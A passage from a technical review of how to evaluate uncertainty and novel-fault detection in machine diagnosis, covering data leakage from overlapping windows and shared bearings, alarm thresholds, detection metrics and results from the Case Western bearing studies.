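In the first setting, detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies did best when every test anomaly was of a known type. As the share of unknown types grew, their performance fell sharply, below that of general-purpose gradient-boosted decision trees and tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables of data). In the other two settings, the specialised detectors were behind even when every anomaly was of a known type. Detectors that mainly model normal data held steady but were usually no better than methods that use no labels. One of them, GANomaly, improved as the share of unknown types grew in the second setting, where the unknown anomalies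 were the obvious ones.

A plot of defects in metal nuts illustrates the problem with the specialised detectors. One of them, DevNet, scored known defects high and unknown ones near zero, even when the unknown ones lay close to the known ones.

Yao and colleagues also ran a simpler split by class, with one anomaly type known and all the others unknown, and found the same trends. This shows that the decline does not depend on their choice of distances. However, the metal-nut set has only 93 anomalies across four types, so a result for any one type would be noisy.

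These detectors output anomaly scores, so the benchmark shows how well alarms work for unseen fault types but does not directly test whether uncertainty rises. It also measures distance from normal data rather than from known faults. For a diagnoser, the distance to the nearest known fault is more relevant, because two faults equally far from normal data can be close together or far apart.

### Overlapping windows

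The comparison also needs familiar test data, and the usual way of cutting a signal into overlapping windows can make these data far too easy. Jalayer and colleagues cut their recordings into windows of 512 readings and started a new window every 200 readings. Each window shares 512 − 200 = 312 readings, or 61%, with the next one, and 112 with the one after that.

They then randomly assigned 70% of the windows outside the withheld class to training. A typical test window from a familiar class overlaps four others, two on each side. The chance that at least one of the four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. The chance that both immediate neighbours are in the training set is 0.7², or 49%. In that case, all 512 readings in the test window also appear in training, at different positions within a window.

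Test windows of the withheld type have no near-copies in the training set, unlike those of the familiar types. This probably exaggerates the difference in uncertainty between them, although the study did not measure that effect. Training pushes a network towards high confidence on the windows it learns from. A near-copy of one of those windows will tend to produce similar features and similar confidence, so entropy on the familiar test data will be low. A score based on distance to the nearest training window would also be low. The AUROC can then rise even if the detector responds no more strongly to the new fault.

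If the familiar validation windows are also near-copies, their uncertainty is artificially low, and a threshold based on them will cause more false alarms on new recordings. In three of the six rounds, the familiar-data threshold for one of Jalayer and colleagues' ensembles was an entropy of 0.0001, out of a maximum of 1.609 for five known classes. Such a low threshold is consistent with near-copies in the validation data, but the classes may simply have been easy to tell apart.

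The simplest remedy is to make the step between windows as long as each window so that they don't overlap, as *ST-GAT* (2026) does with network traffic. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) keeps the overlap but first divides the raw signal into continuous chunks, assigns each chunk to training or test, and then cuts windows within it. Both methods keep any reading from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the sets are still not independent because separate stretches of one recording share a bearing, mounting and background noise.

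You can check for overlap by listing the positions of the first and last readings in every window and counting the test windows that share any reading with a training window. The count should be zero. Searching for identical recordings is also worthwhile. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of 128 time-series datasets, found test series identical to training series in 17 of them. In one, 67 of the 180 test series were copies. This search cannot replace the check on positions, because it misses windows that are shifted by 200 readings.

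Overlapping windows also make results look more certain than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that 75% overlap gives about four times as many rows as no overlap, but not four times as many independent tests. Even without overlap, Vieira and colleagues drew up to 240 test segments from only 24 signals. Error bars should therefore be based on the number of recordings or, preferably, the number of physical parts.

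### A new fault or a new bearing

Even if no reading appears in both the training and test sets, the same physical bearing can. A model may then identify the bearing and predict its label from that, without learning what the fault looks like. Vieira and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data from 48 bearings, in which some features carry information about the fault and others only identify the bearing. The best possible accuracy from the fault features is 90.3%. A logistic regression exceeded that when the test set included bearings from training, which it could do only by using the features that identify the bearing. It also did better than a small decision tree on that test, but the tree did better on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

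Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition such as load, and one did not explain its split. None used separate bearings for training and testing, and 16 reported results of 98% or more. In earlier studies that did separate bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Training on fewer bearings may have caused some of that fall, so Vieira and colleagues advise keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. The same comparison would work for uncertainty if it were measured in one model on familiar faults, first from training bearings and then from new ones.

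A new fault type usually comes with a new bearing. In the Case Western Reserve University data, which Jalayer and colleagues use, each combination of fault type and size has its own bearing. Withholding a fault type therefore also withholds its bearings, while a random split of the familiar faults puts windows from the same bearings in both the training and test sets. Suppose average entropy is 0.05 for familiar faults on training bearings, 0.40 for familiar faults on new bearings, and 0.45 for the withheld fault. Entropy for the withheld fault is 0.40 higher than for familiar faults on training bearings, but the change of bearing alone accounts for 0.35 of that difference.

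Healthy data are harder to split by bearing because the Case Western set has only one pair of healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. Vieira and colleagues train on healthy signals from one end and test on those from the other. This separates the bearings, but it also changes the sensor and its position.

A University of Ottawa dataset allows a better control. It has 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types, and each was recorded healthy, then with a weak fault, then with a strong one, all at the same load and speed. To withhold cage faults, evaluators can remove all five cage-fault bearings from training, including their healthy recordings. If the score is already high on those healthy recordings, it is responding to something other than the fault.

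Recording sessions can cause the same problem. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses data from normal operation and five kinds of attack on a power grid, each recorded in a separate session of a few minutes. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the classes, fell from 0.96 with shuffled windows to 0.88 when it was trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Both the earlier and the later windows of an attack come from the same session, so the time-based split does not remove the link between attack and session. Withholding one of these attacks would therefore also withhold its session.

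Performance can be much lower on a device or person absent from the training data. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a smartphone in a mine from the local magnetic field. A random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with testing on a new phone, and by 0.41 compared with testing on a new person carrying it. They treat the random-split result only as an upper bound.

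Evaluators can check for differences in recording conditions by tabulating fault type against part, session, load, speed and sensor. If a withheld type has a value that no familiar type shares, they need familiar recordings with that value too. If none exist, the data cannot show whether uncertainty rose because of the fault or the recording conditions, and evaluators should say so when they report results for that type. They can also train a simple classifier to tell healthy recordings from different sessions apart. If it succeeds easily, the sessions differ in ways that could affect the uncertainty score.

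### Close relatives and pretrained models

Withholding one fault class can leave similar faults in training under other labels. In Jalayer and colleagues' study, three of the six classes are damage to the outer ring at different positions relative to the load, so withholding one of them leaves the other two in training.

Leaving related faults in training makes the test easier for an alarm, since damage that resembles a known fault is likely to trigger it. For a diagnoser, it could make the test easier or harder. The network might confidently label the withheld fault as a related one, which counts as a failure in the test but may lead to the correct repair. Or it might divide the probability between the two related faults, which raises entropy because both labels partly fit. A fault unrelated to any in training would not produce that rise.

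The same issue arises in Roy and colleagues' attack data. One of their test families, DDoS-HOIC, floods a server with requests, and the tuning families include GoldenEye and Slowloris, which also try to overwhelm web servers. Their AUROC was 0.93 on DDoS-HOIC and 0.83 on infiltration, a test family with no obviously similar tuning family. DDoS-HOIC and infiltration differ in other ways too, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the similar tuning families helped.

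Evaluators can look for closely related fault types by training a separate classifier on all the types and using it only for this check. Types that it often confuses are probably close relatives. Evaluators can then withhold the whole group, for example all three outer-ring positions, and report the result beside the one for withholding a single position. They can also list which known labels the detector gave the withheld recordings. If nearly all of them were labelled as one related type, the test provides little evidence about faults of a different kind.

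Pretraining can expose a model to a fault type before the evaluators withhold it. A network pretrained on a large collection of photographs may already have features for the withheld class, and a language model may have read detailed accounts of a failure that is missing from its labelled examples. In both cases, the type is missing only from the last stage of training. Yao and colleagues suggest that pretraining is one reason why tabular foundation models coped better with unknown types. That advantage is real if the models learned patterns that apply to many kinds of data, but misleading if the pretraining data contained the test types.

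If the pretraining data are open, evaluators can search them for the withheld type, including under other names. If the data are closed, it is safer to withhold a type first recorded after the data's cutoff date. Evaluators can also train the same network from random starting weights and compare the scores. If this network responds more weakly to the withheld type, that does not prove that the pretraining data included it, because pretraining often improves features in general. A more informative check is whether pretraining helps mainly with types that its data probably contain, or equally with types that they almost certainly lack.

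## Thresholds and metrics

After scoring the familiar test data and the withheld fault type, evaluators must choose the score that triggers an alarm and a way to summarise the results. Either choice can make the same detector look good or bad.

### From a score to an alarm

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a quantile of familiar scores. To allow 1% false alarms, an engineer scores 10,000 familiar validation recordings, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 9,900th. Any later recording that scores higher raises an alarm. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, familiar data are enough to choose a false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms off against missed faults also takes OOD data. (A later section covers what a limited number of recordings can guarantee about the rate.)

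Some detectors use the highest validation score as the threshold, so their false-alarm rate depends on the size of the validation set. If N validation scores and the score of a new familiar input come from the same source, without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so it exceeds all the others with probability 1/(N + 1). Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined this rule in software that detects intrusions on computers. When they kept only a sample of one model's validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores were unchanged.

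The quartile rule is an old way of spotting outliers:

τ = Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)

Jalayer and colleagues set their familiar-data threshold at Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the familiar scores. They take this rule from a 2022 study by Han and Li. Its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the score distribution. The rule flags 0.35% of familiar inputs if their scores follow a normal distribution, but 4.8% if they follow an exponential one, which has a longer upper tail. In Jalayer and colleagues' tests, it flagged between 9.0% and 14.9% of familiar recordings on average, depending on the network. An operator who can tolerate only 1% would do better to set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the familiar scores.

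Jalayer and colleagues' other threshold maximises F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of unseen-type inputs that raise an alarm. Trying every entropy value in the validation set gives the threshold with the highest F1, which combines the two. For the best ensemble tested, switching from the quartile rule to this threshold cut average false alarms from 10.3% to 1.8%, but detection fell from 97.5% to 89.1%. The stated reason for preferring this threshold is that people have fewer alarms to check. However, computing recall and F1 requires recordings of the withheld type, and a truly unseen type has none. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can instead choose a higher quantile of the scores for familiar inputs.

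The best F1 threshold also depends on how common the unseen type is. Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unseen-type scores have the same distribution but with mean 2. With five familiar inputs for every unseen one, as in Jalayer and colleagues' data, the best threshold is about 1.5, which catches about 70% of unseen cases. With 999 familiar inputs for every unseen one, the best threshold is about 3.1, which catches only 14%. To set this threshold for a future fault, an engineer would have to know both its scores and its frequency.

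A second withheld fault type can be used in place of the unseen one to set the threshold, but the false-alarm rate then depends on which type is chosen. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a detection method based on the top softmax probability, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 4.3% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images from one collection of photographs and 50.9% of images of house numbers. Moving the threshold to the point where the two error rates were equal on CIFAR-100 reduced the misses to 0.5% and 17.0%, but raised false alarms to 19.6%. The paper recommends setting one threshold, on familiar data or a separate OOD set, and keeping it for every OOD test set. Users could not reproduce results obtained by adjusting the threshold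 to each test set.

The more freely evaluators fit a detector to stand-in data, the less the result generalises to other data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a linear combination of a network's features to separate CIFAR-100 images from OOD images. When they fitted it on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was 0.945. When they fitted it on the other OOD datasets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that had used no OOD data. The fit had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate OOD validation set did not inflate the results. By analogy, evaluators can reasonably use a second withheld fault to choose one setting, but a detector with many weights fitted to that fault may only learn to recognise it.

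Even two halves of one dataset can need different thresholds. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used Mahalanobis distance to reject doubtful outputs from a cough detector. A threshold tuned on the validation half gave an F1 of 82% there and 34% on the test half. One possible cause is that the reference mean and covariance were computed from coughs in the same validation half, which would have made those coughs look unusually close to the reference. Engineers can avoid this by fitting the score on one set of familiar recordings and setting the threshold on another. The paper uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold, but anyone who installs the detector still has to choose one.

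### Is the average higher?

Write S⁺ for the score of a random unseen-type input, S⁻ for that of a random familiar one, and E for an average. The mean difference is

Δ = E[S⁺] − E[S⁻]

In the example with normal distributions, Δ = 2. Δ depends on the units of the score, so *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) divides it by the standard deviation of the normal machines' scores. Both versions test only whether the average is higher, and a single extreme score can raise the average, as in the earlier example of ten recordings.

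Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, because AUROC doesn't show how far apart the two groups of scores are. If every familiar input scores 0.49 and every unseen one 0.51, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin the detector. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 leave far more room for error. AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1. It takes the area under the false-alarm rate as the threshold t moves from 0 to 1, does the same for the miss rate, and averages the two:

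AUTC = ½ [ ∫₀¹ Pr(S⁻ > t) dt + ∫₀¹ Pr(S⁺ ≤ t) dt ]

A perfect detector with full separation scores 0 and a random one 0.5. For scores between 0 and 1, the first integral equals E[S⁻] and the second equals 1 − E[S⁺], so the formula reduces to

AUTC = (1 − Δ) / 2

AUTC is therefore a rescaled mean difference and has the same weakness. For those ten recordings, the AUROC is 0.10, much worse than chance, but the AUTC is 0.48, slightly better than chance.

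AUTC can also favour the detector that misses more. On one set of OOD photographs, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an AUTC of 0.336 for ODIN and 0.264 for SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. Lower is better, so SNGP ranks first by AUTC, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 14.1% of the OOD images, while ODIN missed 4.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled and that it weights both kinds of error equally, and they advise also reporting results at a fixed threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) discusses AUTC for monitoring arc welding, where an engineer would need the fixed-threshold results to know how many alarms to expect.

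### Does the unseen type usually rank higher?

AUROC tests the second reading of "uncertainty rises", that an unseen-type input usually scores higher than a familiar one. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, write it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. In the example, S⁺ − S⁻ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below x.

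AUROC covers every possible false-alarm rate, including many that no operator would accept. Partial AUROC covers only the low rates, up to 10% in the DCASE challenge, a yearly competition for detecting faulty machines by sound. With that limit, each anomalous clip is compared only with the highest-scoring tenth of the normal clips. Partial AUROC is closer to practice than full AUROC, but it still averages over many thresholds.

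AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also summarises ranking but depends on how rare the unseen type is. Moving the threshold down through the distinct scores j = 1, 2, … gives a series of precisions Pⱼ and recalls Rⱼ, starting from R₀ = 0:

AUPR = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ

A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of unseen-type inputs in the test data. In the example, AUPR is about 0.92 when half the inputs are unseen-type and about 0.06 when one in a thousand is, while AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare because AUROC can look too optimistic. AUPR only helps if the test data have a realistic share of unseen-type inputs or the evaluators reweight the data to match one.

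AUROC and AUPR can rank detectors differently. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that outlines instruments in surgical video. On 825 frames, of which the network got 14 badly wrong, the monitor's AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.764 for the network's entropy. But entropy had the higher AUPR, 0.635 against 0.468. Although entropy ranked failures less well overall, a larger share of its highest-scoring frames were failures.

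### Does it cross the threshold?

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures detection at a threshold that an operator could actually set. If t₁ is the score that 1% of familiar inputs exceed, then

Recall at 1% false alarms = Pr(S⁺ > t₁)

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) includes this measure with N% in place of 1%. In the example, t₁ = 2.33 and recall is Φ(2 − 2.33), or 37%. The detector therefore misses nearly two thirds of unseen faults, even though its AUROC of 0.92 sounds excellent. Allowing 5% false alarms raises recall to 64%.

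FPR95 is the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. It has two meanings because papers differ on which class is positive.

- *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats anomalous inputs as positive. Its threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged.
- *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as positive. Its threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs also accepted.

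*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats OOD inputs as the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images are classified correctly. A reader therefore has to check how each paper set its threshold, since the choice of positive class may not show how.

In the example, both versions equal 36% because the two distributions have the same spread. If the unseen scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, catching 95% of them would flag 90% of familiar inputs, while accepting 95% of familiar inputs would let through 43% of unseen ones. The first version takes its threshold from the unseen type's scores, so nobody could choose it in advance. The second version is one minus recall at 5% false alarms, and its threshold depends only on familiar data.

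| Measure | What it tests | Value in the example | Changes with rarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Higher average | 2 | No |
| AUTC | Higher average | 0.40 after mapping scores from −4…6 to 0…1 | No |
| AUROC | Higher ranking | 0.92 | No |
| AUPR | Higher ranking, mainly among the top scores | 0.92 at one in two; 0.06 at one in 1,000 | Yes |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | Crossing a preset threshold | 37% | No |
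| FPR95, unseen type positive | False alarms needed to catch 95% | 36% of familiar inputs flagged | No |
| FPR95, familiar type positive | Crossing a preset threshold | 36% of unseen inputs accepted | No |

Real detectors can fail even more clearly at a fixed threshold. Cai and colleagues tested one on a simulated network of linked nodes, using nodes of a new class as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 0.61, which suggests a weak but usable signal. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar nodes, however, it accepted 91.6% of the new ones. It therefore caught 8.4% of them, compared with the 5% expected from flagging 5% of all nodes at random.

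The choice of measure doesn't always change which detector ranks best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared rankings by FPR95 with rankings by AUGRC, which averages the rate of undetected errors over all thresholds. In 83% of 48 settings, the best method by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95. That agreement is partly due to ties, because the top group averaged 4.1 methods by FPR95 and 2.5 by AUGRC. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tests agents that learn by trial and error, the measures agreed on simple anomalies but diverged on harder ones. Some detectors ranked anomalies well but were slow to cross their alarm threshold. Evaluators should also report that delay when the detector is meant for a machine that can fail while running.

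A diagnoser may need more than one threshold, because it can mislabel known faults as well as encounter unknown ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, for systems with one score for OOD inputs and another for likely misclassifications. Each score has its own threshold, and the system uses both to decide whether to accept a prediction. This suits diagnosers well, because detecting OOD inputs and detecting misclassifications were only weakly related abilities in Paplhám and colleagues' CIFAR-10H tests.

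### When unseen faults are rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of inputs are of the unseen type,

Precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is of the unseen fault type, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 90 of the 100 unseen faults and also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so about 4% of its 2,088 alarms are real. On a balanced test set, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98%. If unseen faults remained at one input in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

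Solkhan and colleagues' cough detector had this problem on 2,000 sound clips, 40 of them coughs. Its accuracy was 97.2%, below the 98% that a program would score by never reporting a cough, and only 40% of its alarms were real. These figures imply that it caught 32 coughs and flagged 48 of the other 1,960 clips, a false-alarm rate of just 2.4%.

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector runs. If it scores one window per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 864 false alarms a day on a healthy machine. Test results should therefore include the rate and either the number of false alarms per day or the share of alarms that would be real at a plausible fault frequency.

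### The worst type

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, give an extreme example from accounting of how an overall figure can hide missed types. They added five types of anomaly to a company's ledger of about 280,000 entries and had detectors rank the entries for an auditor. Three detectors each put 98 anomalies, on average, in their top 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of those were of a single type, entries in an account nobody had used before, so an auditor who read all 100 would have learned almost nothing about the other four types.

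Their remedy is to compute recall for each type separately and limit how much any one type can add to the score. With 100 entries to review and five types, hits beyond the 20th for any type add nothing. By this measure, a detector that found only a third as many anomalies, but across several types, scored higher (at least 0.284 against at most 0.226). A fault test can do the same more simply by listing each type's recall at one false-alarm rate and marking the lowest.

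Under the quartile rule, Jalayer and colleagues' ensemble of four identically designed networks detected 93.9% of withheld recordings on average, but only 77.2% when the withheld fault was outer-ring damage at one particular position. That round also had the highest false-alarm rate, 19.3%, so the gap would probably have been wider if the threshold had been set to give every round the same false-alarm rate.

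The lowest recall across fault types is noisy when each type has few recordings. If a detector truly catches 90% of each of six types and the test has 20 independent recordings per type, the lowest measured recall will average about 81%. A low recall for one type is a reason to collect more recordings of that type, and an interval around each recall shows how uncertain it is.

### False alarms on harmless changes

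A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on familiar data may give far more when a healthy machine runs under a new load. In the running example, if such a machine's scores follow N(1,1), the threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 9% of its inputs. If only 2% of the healthy test data came from the new load, the pooled rate would be 1.2%, too close to 1% to reveal the problem. Evaluators therefore need a separate false-alarm rate for benign novelty, measured at the threshold they set on familiar data.

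*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind called full-spectrum detection, in which the model should reject new classes but still accept and correctly label known classes under changed conditions. The DCASE challenge also scores the changed condition separately. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) explains that each detector trains on 990 normal clips from the original condition and 10 from a changed one, such as a different speed or load, and must use one threshold for both conditions.

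The organisers' baseline shows why the separate score matters. For one machine type, its AUROC was 0.756 when they compared anomalous clips with normal clips from the original condition, but 0.379 with normal clips from the changed condition, so a normal clip from the changed condition got a higher anomaly score than an anomalous clip about 62% of the time. The official result is the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for both conditions and the partial AUROC, taken over all machine types. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) notes that this mean penalises imbalance, giving 0.18 for values of 0.9 and 0.1, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The official result is a good way to rank competitors, but an operator still needs the separate figures.

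Pham and colleagues found the same problem in surgical video. They degraded the frames with blur, noise and other effects, then measured how often the monitor raised an alarm on frames where the model had still outlined the instruments correctly. This false alarm rate was 8.0% at the mildest of five degradation levels and 40.4% at the middle one, even though the monitor's AUROC for telling failures from correct outlines in degraded frames was 0.946. In Moon and colleagues' study, network connections of a kind missing from the validation data caused most of one model's false alarms. A language-model monitor described in a later section raises extra false alarms on Swahili text.

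### Intervals for correlated recordings

Because windows from one bearing tend to score alike, a confidence interval that treats them as independent will usually be far too narrow. For an average over n windows, with m windows per bearing and a correlation of ρ between windows from the same bearing, the equivalent number of independent windows is

n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

Ten bearings with 200 windows each give 2,000 windows. If ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

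The cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole bearings. The evaluators draw bearings at random with replacement, keep every window from each bearing they draw, and recompute the AUROC or recall. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the threshold came from a sample of familiar machines, they should also resample those machines and reset the threshold each time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that the equivalent method for its test items gives valid intervals as the number of items grows, and explains that resampling single rows makes the intervals too narrow.

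Pham and colleagues' 825 video frames came from only three operations. Resampling whole operations gave a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.99 for their monitor's AUROC of 0.877, and 0.41 to 0.90 for entropy's AUROC of 0.764. The monitor could therefore be nearly perfect or no better than chance, and the data give little reason to prefer it to entropy on undegraded video.

Even these wide intervals are rough. Three operations can form only ten different resamples, no matter how many are drawn. One of the three contained no failures, so Pham and colleagues had to discard the 195 draws out of 5,000 that consisted of that operation alone. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) resampled whole recordings and also got resamples with a missing class. At some point in the forecast, 1,100 of its 10,000 resamples contained only one class, and it describes the resulting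 intervals as approximate.

If a withheld fault comes from a single bearing, as each fault of a given size does in the Case Western data, resampling can't show how much its score would vary between bearings. Evaluators need a second bearing with the same fault to measure that, because more windows from the first don't help. An interval over bearings also doesn't cover fault types outside the test. For those, the sample size is the number of fault types tested, which a later section discusses.

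## Results for machines, sensors and robots

Jalayer and colleagues first posted their bearing study in December 2024 and describe it as the first comprehensive comparison of uncertainty methods for faults in rotating machines. They ran the same test on four models six times, withholding a different class each time.

### The Case Western bearing study

The six classes are a healthy machine, an inner-ring fault, a ball fault, and an outer-ring fault in three positions relative to the load. Jalayer and colleagues cut 2,624 windows from each class and compared these models:

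- a dropout network with convolutional layers (which slide small filters along the signal) and a recurrent layer (which reads the result in order), run ten times per window
- a Bayesian network with similar convolutional layers and random weights in its later layers, also run ten times
- an ensemble of four small convolutional networks with the same design
- a mixed ensemble of two such networks and two with a recurrent layer.

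The score was the total entropy of the averaged prediction. One threshold came from the quartile rule, and the other was the one with the best F1.

The table shows the average share of withheld windows that each model flagged, both over all six rounds and over the five rounds that withheld a fault. False alarms are averaged over all six rounds.

| Model | Quartile rule, six rounds | Quartile rule, five faults | False alarms | F1 rule, six rounds | F1 rule, five faults | False alarms |
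|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 71.4% | 77.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 73.6% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian | 70.4% | 76.2% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Identical ensemble | 93.9% | 93.4% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 3.3% |
| Mixed ensemble | 97.5% | 97.6% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 1.8% |

(The 89.1% is the printed average. The six rounds behind it average 89.4%.)

The five-fault average better indicates performance on new faults, because the remaining round withheld the healthy state. Healthy recordings are usually the easiest to collect, so an operator is unlikely to have a classifier trained without them. In that round, the dropout and Bayesian networks flagged only about 41% of the withheld windows under the quartile rule, even though their average entropy was higher on the healthy class than on the others. Excluding the round raises the average for each of these two networks by about six points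 and hardly changes the averages for the ensembles.

A looser threshold does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Under the quartile rule, the mixed ensemble and the dropout network had similar false-alarm rates (10.3% and 9.0%), but the ensemble caught 26 percentage points more of the withheld windows. The identical ensemble and the Bayesian network had even closer false-alarm rates, and the ensemble caught 23 points more.

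The cause of the advantage is less clear. The networks in the identical ensemble have a simpler design than the dropout network, so the models differ in architecture as well as in how they estimate uncertainty. Jalayer and colleagues did not test an ordinary network of either design on its own, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from combining four networks and how much from using simpler ones.

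They cite Han and Li's 2022 paper on deep ensembles for machine faults for the idea that combining different designs improves an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Their own results only partly support this. Almost all of the mixed ensemble's lead in detection came from the outer-ring fault at right angles to the load, where it flagged 100% and the ensemble of identical designs flagged 77.2%. Over the other five rounds, both detected about 97%. The stronger argument for the mixed ensemble is that it had fewer false alarms in five of the six rounds.

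When each outer-ring fault was held out, two closely related faults remained in the training data, so the inner-ring and ball faults are the stricter test. On those two, average detection under the quartile rule was about 68% for dropout, 73% for the Bayesian network, 97% for the identical ensemble and 94% for the mixed one. These averages cover only two fault types from one test rig, and the overlapping windows probably made the familiar data look too familiar.

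Jalayer and colleagues also added noise to recordings of known classes. Under the quartile rule, the mixed ensemble flagged 87% to 100% of the windows with strong noise, depending on the kind of noise, and 48% to 59% of those with slight noise. A flag from this system may therefore indicate noise rather than a new fault.

The ensembles took about two and a half times as long to train as the other models. But they scored the test set in less than half the time, because they made four predictions per window instead of ten.

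### Another test on the same bearings

Song, Lee and colleagues used the same Case Western data in *Diagnostics for Mechanical Systems with Unknown Fault Modes*, a paper for the 2026 European conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society. They compared scores instead of ways to build an ensemble. They converted each signal window into an image of its frequencies over time, trained one type of network on the healthy state and four faults, then tested it on four other faults, one at a time.

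All of the withheld faults are variations on known ones, so the test is closer to presenting a known fault at an unseen size than a fault nobody has recorded. The training data included ball faults 7 and 21 thousandths of an inch across, and one of the withheld faults was a ball fault 14 thousandths across. The others were an inner-ring fault and an outer-ring fault of new sizes, and an outer-ring fault at a new position and size.

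The table shows recall at a 5% false-alarm rate for each withheld fault.

| Score | Outer ring, new size | Ball, new size | Inner ring, new size | Outer ring, new position and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 100% | 68% | 97% | 51% |
| ODIN | 57% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity to class average | 100% | 69% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with contrastive training | 100% | 96% | 100% | 74% |

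The last row shows the method Song and colleagues propose. Contrastive training pulls the features of windows from one class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The score is the product of a window's features and the average features of the class the network predicts, and a window with a low score counts as unfamiliar.

They report an average recall of 98.6% and an average AUROC of 0.994 for this method, but the four results average 92.4% and 0.982. They use the last fault in the table to illustrate how contrastive training separates an unseen fault from the known ones. A plot of the features does show a more distinct cluster, but recall on that fault fell from 89% to 74%.

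Mahalanobis distance did better than the proposed method and missed almost none of the withheld faults. This is surprising because the related method DDU did much worse than a plain softmax network on near OOD photographs in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark. One possible explanation is that bearing faults of different sizes are easier to tell apart than similar photographs. Another is that the distance partly reflected differences between bearings, since each withheld fault came from its own bearing and the known classes were not tested on separate bearings.

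ODIN adjusts the softmax probabilities with a temperature and a small change to the input. On these data, the adjustment made detection much worse. ODIN missed more than 80% of the withheld windows, despite its good results on photographs.

### Mild versions of known faults

A machine fault often starts small, but maintenance records tend to describe severe cases. A classifier trained on those records will have no examples of a known fault's early stage, which looks much more like a healthy machine than like the severe fault.

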